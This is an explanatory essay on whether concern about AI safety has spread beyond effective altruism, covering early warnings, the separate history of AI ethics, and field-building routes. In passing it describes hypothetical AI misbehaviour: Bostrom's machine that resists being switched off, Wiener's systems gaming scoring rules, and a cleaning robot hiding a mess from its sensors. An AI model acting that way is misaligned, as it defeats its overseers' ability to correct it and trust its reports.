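# Has concern about AI safety and ethics spread beyond effective altruism?

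## What are effective altruism, AI safety and AI ethics, and what would count as spread?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape between about 2009 and 2011. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control involving capable AI systems. For some fifteen years, many of its people and much of its money came from EA. Governments, companies, campaigners and academics now seem to talk about the same dangers. Some critics regard this wider alarm as a product of EA, while others think it is now independent of the movement. The dispute has reached official politics. According to La Opinión's *Detrás del temor a la IA en Silicon Valley hay una filosofía* (2026), US Defense Department accounts circulated the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

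### The movement and its neighbours

Effective altruism's intellectual starting point is an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child. Singer argued that distance should make no moral difference, so people who could save lives in faraway countries should give up money and comfort to do so, and should sacrifice considerably more than a set of clothes.

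An October 2026 explainer by the news agency AFP, published in The Standard, traces the idea from Singer to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start in 2007. Existing evaluations focused on overheads and executive pay, but GiveWell's founders wanted to know how much good a charity did. In November 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income throughout their working lives. Twenty-three people signed at the start, and almost 11,500 in 120 countries have now signed, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). The original pledge concerned poverty in developing countries. In 2014 the organisation changed the wording to improving the lives of others, which let signatories give to animal welfare or the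 prevention of technological catastrophe instead.

The movement's three main causes are still global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, told AFP that the last is the most controversial. EA's concern about AI belongs to this third cause and comes from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists apply Singer's point about distance in space to distance in time. If people not yet born count as much as people alive today, and there may be enormously many of them, then even a small cut in the chance of human extinction is worth a great deal.

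The rationalists are a neighbouring community that grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, though others had worried about machines long before him. The two communities share many members, a habit of reasoning in probabilities and the conviction that preventing extinction should be among the highest priorities. Someone who took the worry from Yudkowsky's circle is therefore poor evidence that it has spread far beyond EA, even if they have never signed a pledge or attended an EA meeting. It makes sense to count ties to the rationalists as EA ties.

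### Two fields and one disputed word

AI ethics is work on bias, fairness, accountability, privacy, labour and power in AI systems already in use. It did not come out of EA. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces it to older traditions of research on the social effects of algorithms, which grew once deployed systems began to do visible harm. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes some of the founding cases, including face-analysis software with unequal error rates across groups and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. The field has its own conferences, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

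AI safety became a recognisable field at about the same time, in the mid-2010s, but had different origins. According to Bo and colleagues, it first focused on alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and grew out of writing on existential risk by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Scholars criticised its ties to EA, longtermism and rationalism for excluding outsiders. The field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems of people and machines.

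So the two traditions are distinct enough. The trouble is the word "safety", which nobody owns.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the widest use of the term "AI safety". Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes research on bias and privacy as well as research on runaway systems. They contrast this with a Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They argue that many researchers profess the wide conception but act as though the catastrophic one were true.

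They judge the three accounts by how well each explains why the field's recognised research belongs together, and by how much harm a field organised on those lines would prevent. Their case on explanation is good. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. A definition restricted to future catastrophes would split this work, including some of it and excluding the rest. The engineering account would exclude other recognised work, the philosophical research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to act against people.

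The case on harm is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a research community that ranks projects purely by the harm they can be expected to prevent would do better than one that automatically favours catastrophic risks, which is close to true by stipulation. They answer the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would still come first if it had the most merit. But that assumes funders and reviewers can see the merit, and a specialised field may exist to protect work on a danger that a general field would neglect. Albergotti (2024) gives a practical version of the objection in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, arguing that America's workplace-safety agency would struggle if it were also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

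Yudkowsky went further, telling Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI systems to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He also guessed that bias researchers were broadening the vocabulary to stop efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, made the milder suggestion that people say which problem they mean.

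Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives the opposite history. She says that academics and technology companies' trust-and-safety teams did the foundational work and always defined AI safety broadly, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute, announced in 2023, tried to narrow the definition to technical problems of future systems. The American institute's mandate at that time ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Albergotti reports that for most of the preceding decade, only a small group of people worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety".

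These histories conflict less than they seem to, because Nelson is describing a body of work and Albergotti is describing a phrase. Insiders also used the phrase for harms other than extinction. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, an influential 2016 agenda described harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real-world systems. Its first author was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

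### How the definition changes the answer

The definition of AI safety can settle whether concern about it has spread beyond EA before anyone looks at the evidence. Under the wide definition, the concern never depended on EA, because people who studied biased algorithms had it from the beginning, so the answer is yes but uninteresting. Under a definition limited to extinction, much of what governments and companies now do in the name of safety doesn't count.

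The number of papers that count as AI safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. They acknowledge that they wrote the definitions the models applied. Their definition of safety is narrow and close to the one that AI companies use in their own safety frameworks. By that definition, 2,182 papers were about safety, and the share rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The wide account would mostly require adding the ethics papers, which brings the total to 6,408, or 9.2% of all the papers. The total falls to 28 papers in six years if it includes only the topics that Silva and Oduro treat as catastrophic, which are control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk.

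The figure of 28 surely understates how many researchers worry about catastrophe. It omits, for example, 113 papers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and a large body of research on the inner workings of models, some of whose authors may have extinction in mind without mentioning it in an abstract. The gap between 28 and 6,408 comes entirely from which work one chooses to count, and other researchers choose differently. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), for instance, counts work on robustness as safety, so its totals are not directly comparable with those of Silva and Oduro.

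The choice of literature also matters. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research and found that it covers a wide range of risks. They take this as a challenge to the view that AI safety is chiefly about existential danger. They are probably right about journals and conferences, but a good deal of the writing on extinction has appeared on forums and in technical reports, and they recommend that later reviews include such material.

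The wide account does not cover all of AI ethics, either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power over others through AI, and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A government could therefore adopt the broadest available idea of AI safety and still neglect some of what AI ethicists care about.

### Who counts as an effective altruist?

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the AI safety community has no formal membership and that nobody can define it precisely, although many of its members arrived through EA. EA itself is hardly better defined. Its size varies greatly depending on whether one counts people who use the label, people who have signed the pledge, people whose work EA donors pay for, people who have worked for EA organisations, or people who live with and marry effective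 altruists.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best example. It is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its leaders say it has little to do with EA. Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement. His sister Daniela, the company's president, told *Wired* that she does not identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated.

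A post on the movement's discussion forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* (2025), contrasted those remarks with a long list of ties between the company and EA. Three of EA's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can, in theory, exercise significant control over the company. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, who had joined Anthropic that January. An Anthropic employee who replied to the post identified as an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who did too. The employee considered the company vastly more EA-flavoured than almost any other large firm, but vastly less so than an EA organisation.

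Another way to count is by who has signed the pledge. An analysis by *The Wall Street Journal*, reported by Infobae, found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the signatories. Dario Amodei signed in 2010, and two more of the seven co-founders, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, have also signed. Infobae does not name Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, among them. But in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), he recalls a car journey with Amodei, when both were doctoral students, that they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. Looking for those causes is the central idea of effective altruism, even when people don't use the name.

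None of these counts is the correct one. Self-description probably gives too low a figure, because the label became damaging to people's reputations. Sam Bankman-Fried, a vocal champion of EA and an early investor in Anthropic, was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud in 2024. The pledge is a record of generosity, and a signature from 2010, when the text still concerned poverty, isn't evidence of the signatory's views on AI. Marriages and shared houses show that people had the chance to exchange ideas, but not that they agreed. People with EA ties also don't all share one position on AI. The same Anthropic employee remarked that much of the strongest opposition to the company is also associated with EA.

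How we count spread should depend on the question. Where someone studied, worked and first heard the argument is better evidence of whether they came to the concern independently than what they now call themselves. Judging whether an organisation could manage without EA requires looking at its budget and staff.

### Four tests of spread

Diffusion is the spread of an idea or practice from the group that first held it to others, who may change it as they adopt it. A concern can spread in one respect but not in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions.

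1. Do people without EA ties hold the concern?
2. Is it the same concern? A person alarmed by biased hiring software and a person alarmed by human extinction may both tell a pollster that AI worries them.
3. Do institutions act on it at a cost, in money, delay or lost freedom of action? Signing a statement is cheap.
4. Would it survive without EA money and staff? This is the hardest to answer, since it asks about a world in which the donors have left, and the evidence can only be indirect.

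Suppose that a ministry sets up an AI safety unit, staffed by career officials who have never heard of Singer or Yudkowsky, to keep hackers out of the government's chatbots. The ministry passes the first test, at least on paper, and may pass the third because it has paid for the unit. It fails the second because protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats does not count as AI safety under the classification rules that Roytburg and Miller used. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws a similar boundary, defining safety as a system's capacity to avoid causing unintended harm, even when no adversary is present. A unit with the same name would pass the second test if its officials feared that a capable model might itself break into other people's computers, which is among the dangers that the frontier developers' own frameworks cover.

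## Did the concern begin with effective altruism?

About sixty years before effective altruism existed, scientists warned that machines might escape human control. Research on biased software also developed independently of the movement. Effective altruism later gave people a reason to choose AI risk over other problems, and it eventually paid many of them to work on it.

### Warnings before the movement

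Writers of satire and fiction raised the concern before effective altruism existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would supplant people, and the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which a robot revolt ends in human extinction.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, presented the idea to radio listeners as a serious possibility in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) went further and said he expected the machines to take control at some stage. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he thought the prospect "remote" but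 "not astronomically remote", and allowed up to a thousand years for it. He mainly feared that something else would take humanity's place at the top.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a fuller account of how things could go wrong in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who had written them. He thought people could probably work out what such a machine was doing, but perhaps not until long after it had done it. If nobody can step in while the machine is running, the outcome depends on the purpose its makers gave it at the start. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wants. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games might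 win under the games' scoring rules even though the country was destroyed.

This is very close to what AI safety researchers now call alignment. The resemblance surprised at least one member of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum. The post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes how much Wiener's article overlaps with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

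I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added another part of the modern argument. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid every human at such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

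But Good was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave this sentence out. They also tend to drop his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In Barrat's reading, Good thought humanity faced so many problems, including war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, that only better thinking could save it. Good's long-time assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

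Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as about robots. He thought all three could produce things that copy themselves, and that a small group with the right knowledge could cause a disaster without rare materials or large factories. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and feared that its descendants would replace humanity. He proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work, under inspections like those for biological weapons but on a far larger scale. Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose optimistic predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that the warnings weren't entirely new and had attracted attention because of Joy's credibility.

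Three months after Joy's article, Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The singularity is the supposed point at which self-improving machines surpass human intelligence. Joy wanted to prevent it, but the institute wanted to bring it about. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official mission until 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky announced much the same long-term purpose in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group.

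The founders thought the danger lay in building such a mind carelessly. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features that he thought would make one benevolent. The Singularity Institute later explained that it feared an AI that would compete with people for the resources they need to stay alive, even though it bore them no malice. It dismissed resentful, rebellious robots as science fiction. The institute's mission gradually changed from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

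None of these people came to the subject by asking how to give to charity. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces their ideas to cybernetics, Wiener's study of control and communication, and to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Timelines Wiki also connects the first AI safety organisations closely with transhumanism, and lists two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key early funders.

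The rationalist community did not yet exist in 2000 either. It grew out of posts that Yudkowsky wrote for a blog started in 2006. However close the two communities are now, effective altruism first took up the concern from Yudkowsky's circle.

### The separate history of AI ethics

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. It disturbed him that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists talked of automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they can. Good had feared machines that understood far more than people, while Weizenbaum was worried about people handing over their judgement to machines that understood nothing.

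Philosophers developed computer ethics into a subject of its own in the 1980s. Historians of the subject often name Wiener as its founder, so he belongs to both traditions. Meanwhile, scholars in science and technology studies were arguing that technical designs contain political choices. *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, discussed cases including airline booking systems whose displays favoured some carriers' flights.

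According to Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, awareness that systems built from data could be biased grew from the mid-2000s, starting among data-mining researchers. Legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. A newsroom then reported a case of this bias that became widely known.

In 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scored how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin and her colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants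 as lower risk, against 28.0% of Black defendants.

The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could be right. In an invented example, 50 of the 100 people in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 do. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it catches 60% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these measures at once. Andrus and colleagues conclude that choosing among them is a moral judgement about which biases matter most.

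The researchers working on such problems had begun to meet at workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency, held alongside the big machine-learning conferences. These grew into the conference now called FAccT, which Andrus and colleagues date to 2017. The proceedings of its first meeting, in 2018, included *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs were wrong 6% to 12% of the time overall, but their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

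This line of work owes little to EA. Most of its founding texts and cases have nothing to do with the movement, and some are decades older than it. Its central concern is also different. Andrus and colleagues describe fairness research and AI safety as siloed fields, the first organised around the risk of inequality and the second around the risk of extinction. An official who worries about a discriminatory benefits system therefore has a separate source for that concern, and is not expressing a weaker form of EA's.

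### What effective altruism added

By about 2011, the people worried about runaway AI had their main arguments and a few rich backers. Effective altruism gave them a way to compare their problem with others. Effective altruists usually rank causes by how large a problem is, how much progress is possible and how few people are already working on it. AI did poorly on the second criterion because nobody knew what would help. But it did extremely well on size, at least for longtermists, and hardly anyone was working on it.

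This way of thinking could persuade a student who had come to EA because of malaria and had no interest in robots. Early supporters of the Singularity Institute feared superhuman machines but were also likely to want them. People who arrived through EA's ranking of causes could share the fear without that hope, as long as they wanted humanity to survive.

The movement also had organizations that could direct people and money to AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a charity founded in Oxford in 2011, advised graduates on which careers would do the most good. Members of Giving What We Can had already pledged money to good causes, and from 2014 the pledge allowed them to give it to AI safety.

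Effective altruists were willing to listen, but they took some persuading. In 2012 Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute explaining why he would not recommend donating to it.

EA's interest in AI safety came before its large donations. Timelines Wiki dates the stronger ties between the two to 2013, but Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, did not make AI safety a focus area until 2016. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had given almost $15 million to MIRI, the organisation Karnofsky had declined to recommend ten years earlier. The money helps to explain how the field grew after 2016, but not why effective altruists took up the subject.

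CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* describes how the philosopher Huw Price, the scientist Martin Rees and the software engineer Tallinn proposed a Cambridge centre to study extinction-level risks from technologies such as biotechnology and AI. Tallinn had become concerned about AI through Yudkowsky's writings. Price and Rees were established Cambridge professors, and Rees had published a book on the threats to humanity's survival in 2003. The centre launched in 2013. Established academics were therefore organising around these risks at about the same time as effective altruists, though one of the centre's three founders came from Yudkowsky's circle.

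### Would the worry have come anyway?

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, said at an EA conference in New York that without the pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report. When AI first became a major EA cause, he found it "a little bit off-putting", but he now says he was totally wrong.

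The history before 2010 gives him some support, because it shows that an idea can be in print for decades, and well known to the right people, without anyone working on it as their job. Turing and Wiener were among the most eminent scientists of their day, and Wiener published his warning in *Science*, yet no research field followed. In 2000 Joy complained that many people who knew about the dangers seemed strangely silent. Some told him that experts had written about all this before, as if that settled the matter.

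The rival explanation is that for most of that time there was little to work on. Joy admitted that throughout his career a thinking machine had seemed very far off, because existing software was so fragile. On this view, people ignored the warnings because computers were weak, and would have stopped ignoring them once computers could write essays and programs, regardless of who funded research. People also kept having the idea independently, which supports this explanation. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of highly capable AI at some length in a 2004 book. Timelines Wiki quotes a MIRI blog post that judged his analysis to be apparently independent of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

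These accounts are hard to tell apart by dates, because EA took up AI in the same few years that machine learning began to improve quickly. Both predict decades of neglect followed by growing alarm. Better evidence would come from people who had no contact with the movement and became worried only when they saw what the new systems could do.

Brandes's "nobody" is still too strong. Too many people had the thought on their own, and capable machines would surely have prompted it in more. It is more plausible that without EA the alarm would have come later, and that fewer people would already have spent years on the problem when it did. The alarm might also have taken a different form. Joy, whose model was arms control, wanted whole lines of research abandoned. Posner worried that machines would become self-aware and refuse to be "bossed around", which is roughly the robot rebellion that the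 Singularity Institute dismissed as science fiction.

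## By what routes did the concern travel?

In 2013 a few effective altruists took AI risk seriously, but hardly any machine-learning researchers or officials did. Ten years later the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement about human extinction, and governments set up institutes to test models. The concern spread partly through books, conferences, student clubs and paid placements. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also alarmed people who hadn't been reached in any of these ways.

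### Three accounts of how ideas spread

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) studied networks of experts that he called epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on how states come to coordinate their policies. Members have recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. They share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members of an ordinary profession may share the standards and even the project, but Haas thought that members of an epistemic community also agree about values and causes.

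In his account, a crisis or a failed policy leaves officials with a technical problem they don't understand, so they look for experts to interpret it. Experts have the most influence when officials have no firm views. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and advisory bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. If he is right, official concern will jump after a surprise, go furthest where the network already has people in place, and persist once they are there.

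Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat the spread of ideas among scholars as organised collective action, rather like a protest movement. Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs to offer, places where members can spend time with potential recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that fits what people in the field already care about. If Frickel and Gross are right, concern about AI should have grown before any shock wherever people had organised to spread it.

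At least one leader of the AI safety field had studied this theory. Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, interviewed Frickel for its website in July 2014 (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel told him that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science, and that ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances. He thought the theory would be most obviously useful to academics who wanted to change the direction of research in their field.

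Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton took a third approach in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. People who join such a group learn its habits of reasoning as well as its conclusions. Their account predicts that recruits will take both into companies, universities and government offices.

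### Inside the AI safety community

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, they examined four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, was paying to work on AI safety. Many of the recipients had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics or physics, and some had studied philosophy. They tended to have read the same few books.

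80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, directed these readers to jobs that might reduce existential risk from AI. Its job board listed posts at first in a small set of organisations and later at Microsoft and in the British government. 80,000 Hours recommended this work partly because so few people were doing it, but Ahmed thinks the field has since received so much money that this argument no longer holds.

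The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize combined forecasting with prize money. The fund's published estimates included a 20% chance that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most mental work, by January 2043, and a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail its future. According to the announcement on the EA Forum, anyone whose published analysis moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000. To the fund's credit, a sceptic could win, but only by arguing in probabilities, posting or linking the argument on one of the community's own forums, and persuading the people who had made the estimates.

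Ahmed also points to research that people post on forums without peer review and that others build on very quickly. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone. He also considers limited independent verification a weakness of mainstream AI research, so it doesn't distinguish the culture of AI safety.

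The study describes well how a community recruits and keeps its members, but it is less useful for measuring spread. A researcher who starts from a list of grants made by an effective altruist donor will mostly find people with ties to effective altruism, and will miss anyone who became worried without such ties. Wang writes that the culture Ahmed describes drives much of today's research and policymaking, but a study of the community's own sites could not establish that.

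How the article was reviewed also matters a little, because the reviewers were sympathetic to the project. Jenna Burrell, one of the article's editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the special issue gathered papers on power in AI that had been hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said, perhaps rightly, that earlier reviewers had objected to criticism of the AI community itself.

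Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. Since 2019 she had been meeting people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they weren't really members and just liked the company.

### From a book to a research agenda

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, gave outsiders a single book to read. Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips kills people because they are in the way of more paperclips. Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers that August.

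In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and people worried about extinction together in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed. The letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction. The research agenda attached to it covered unemployment, law and autonomous weapons as well as the control of very capable machines. A signature shows that someone thought such research respectable, which easily passes the first of the four tests of spread, but it is almost no evidence on the second, whether the signatory had the same concern.

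Within days, Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it announced grants to 37 research projects, with a contribution from Open Philanthropy. Academics could now be paid to work on the problem, as Frickel and Gross would recommend. But money doesn't explain the later growth of every topic. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that funding and research almost never came at the same time. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for governance came before the publications.

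The part of their theory about high-status critics fits less well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no standing in machine learning, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Prominent computer scientists joined a movement that already existed. The most important early one was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped write the 2015 research agenda. He had his own reasons for interest, having asked in 1995, in the standard textbook he co-wrote, what would happen if the field succeeded.

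Machine-learning researchers still lacked specific safety problems to work on. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to protect vases, cover up a mess so that its sensors no longer detected it, or experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket. *Concrete Problems* mentioned superintelligence only to say that one could discuss accidents productively without it, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative.

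Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano had close ties to effective altruism. Amodei had signed the giving pledge, and Christiano was well known on the movement's forums. But readers didn't need such ties to find the vase problem interesting. Navaie traces the idea of alignment as a separate, preventive field from Bostrom through Russell and his co-authors in 2015 to Amodei's paper. Somewhere along that line, it became possible to work on AI safety without having an opinion about extinction. This is the best example of the framing that Frickel and Gross describe, and it is also why the number of people working on these problems is a poor measure of how many of them fear human extinction.

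Concern about other uses of AI spread through workplaces in the same years. Belfield writes that about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 opposing the company's work on Project Maven, an American military programme. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. He thinks such campaigns succeeded partly because skilled AI researchers were scarce and expensive, which gave them bargaining power over their employers. Employees did not need to know about longtermism to use that power.

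### Students and congressional staff

The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes field-building as interventions to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety as an intellectual community. On campuses this meant student groups, reading courses and fellowships. A student might join a group, work through a syllabus on alignment with a facilitator, and then apply to a programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers. Open Philanthropy funded much of this and paid some of the organisers. Frickel and Gross thought a movement needed places like these, where it could have long contact with recruits.

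Ahmed also found that academics could accept funding without adopting the funder's ideas. She told Hendrix that some computer science professors used FTX grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of the money as just another grant. She thinks they failed to ask what ideological project lay behind it. Their behavior could equally suggest that a grant is weak evidence of the recipient's beliefs.

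The route into government was more controversial. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics objected that a donor with strong views on AI was paying people who helped write AI policy. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowship was not meant to promote particular policies and that fellows took instructions from their host offices.

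Both sides can be right, because influence doesn't require instructions. A senator's office with nobody to cover AI might get a free expert who thinks biological weapons are a more urgent problem than biased hiring. The senator still decides what to do, but a different expert would have given the senator different papers to read. This is much like how Haas thought networks work. The influence depends on what the fellows believe, which can't be inferred from their funding alone.

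The scale of the funding is also uncertain. Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he gave no source. *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy committed nearly $3 million to Horizon's first group of fellows.

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter listed propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation among the risks, and cited in support a well-known AI ethics paper on the dangers of large language models. Although the letter used the language of AI ethics, several of the researchers who wrote that paper objected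 publicly. They wanted regulators to deal with the companies' present conduct and thought that talk of powerful digital minds distracted from it.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had supported, published a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement left out the March letter's concerns about jobs and propaganda, so nobody could say that they had signed because of those. It also included no request for action, unlike the March letter, which had called for a pause that the laboratories did not carry out.

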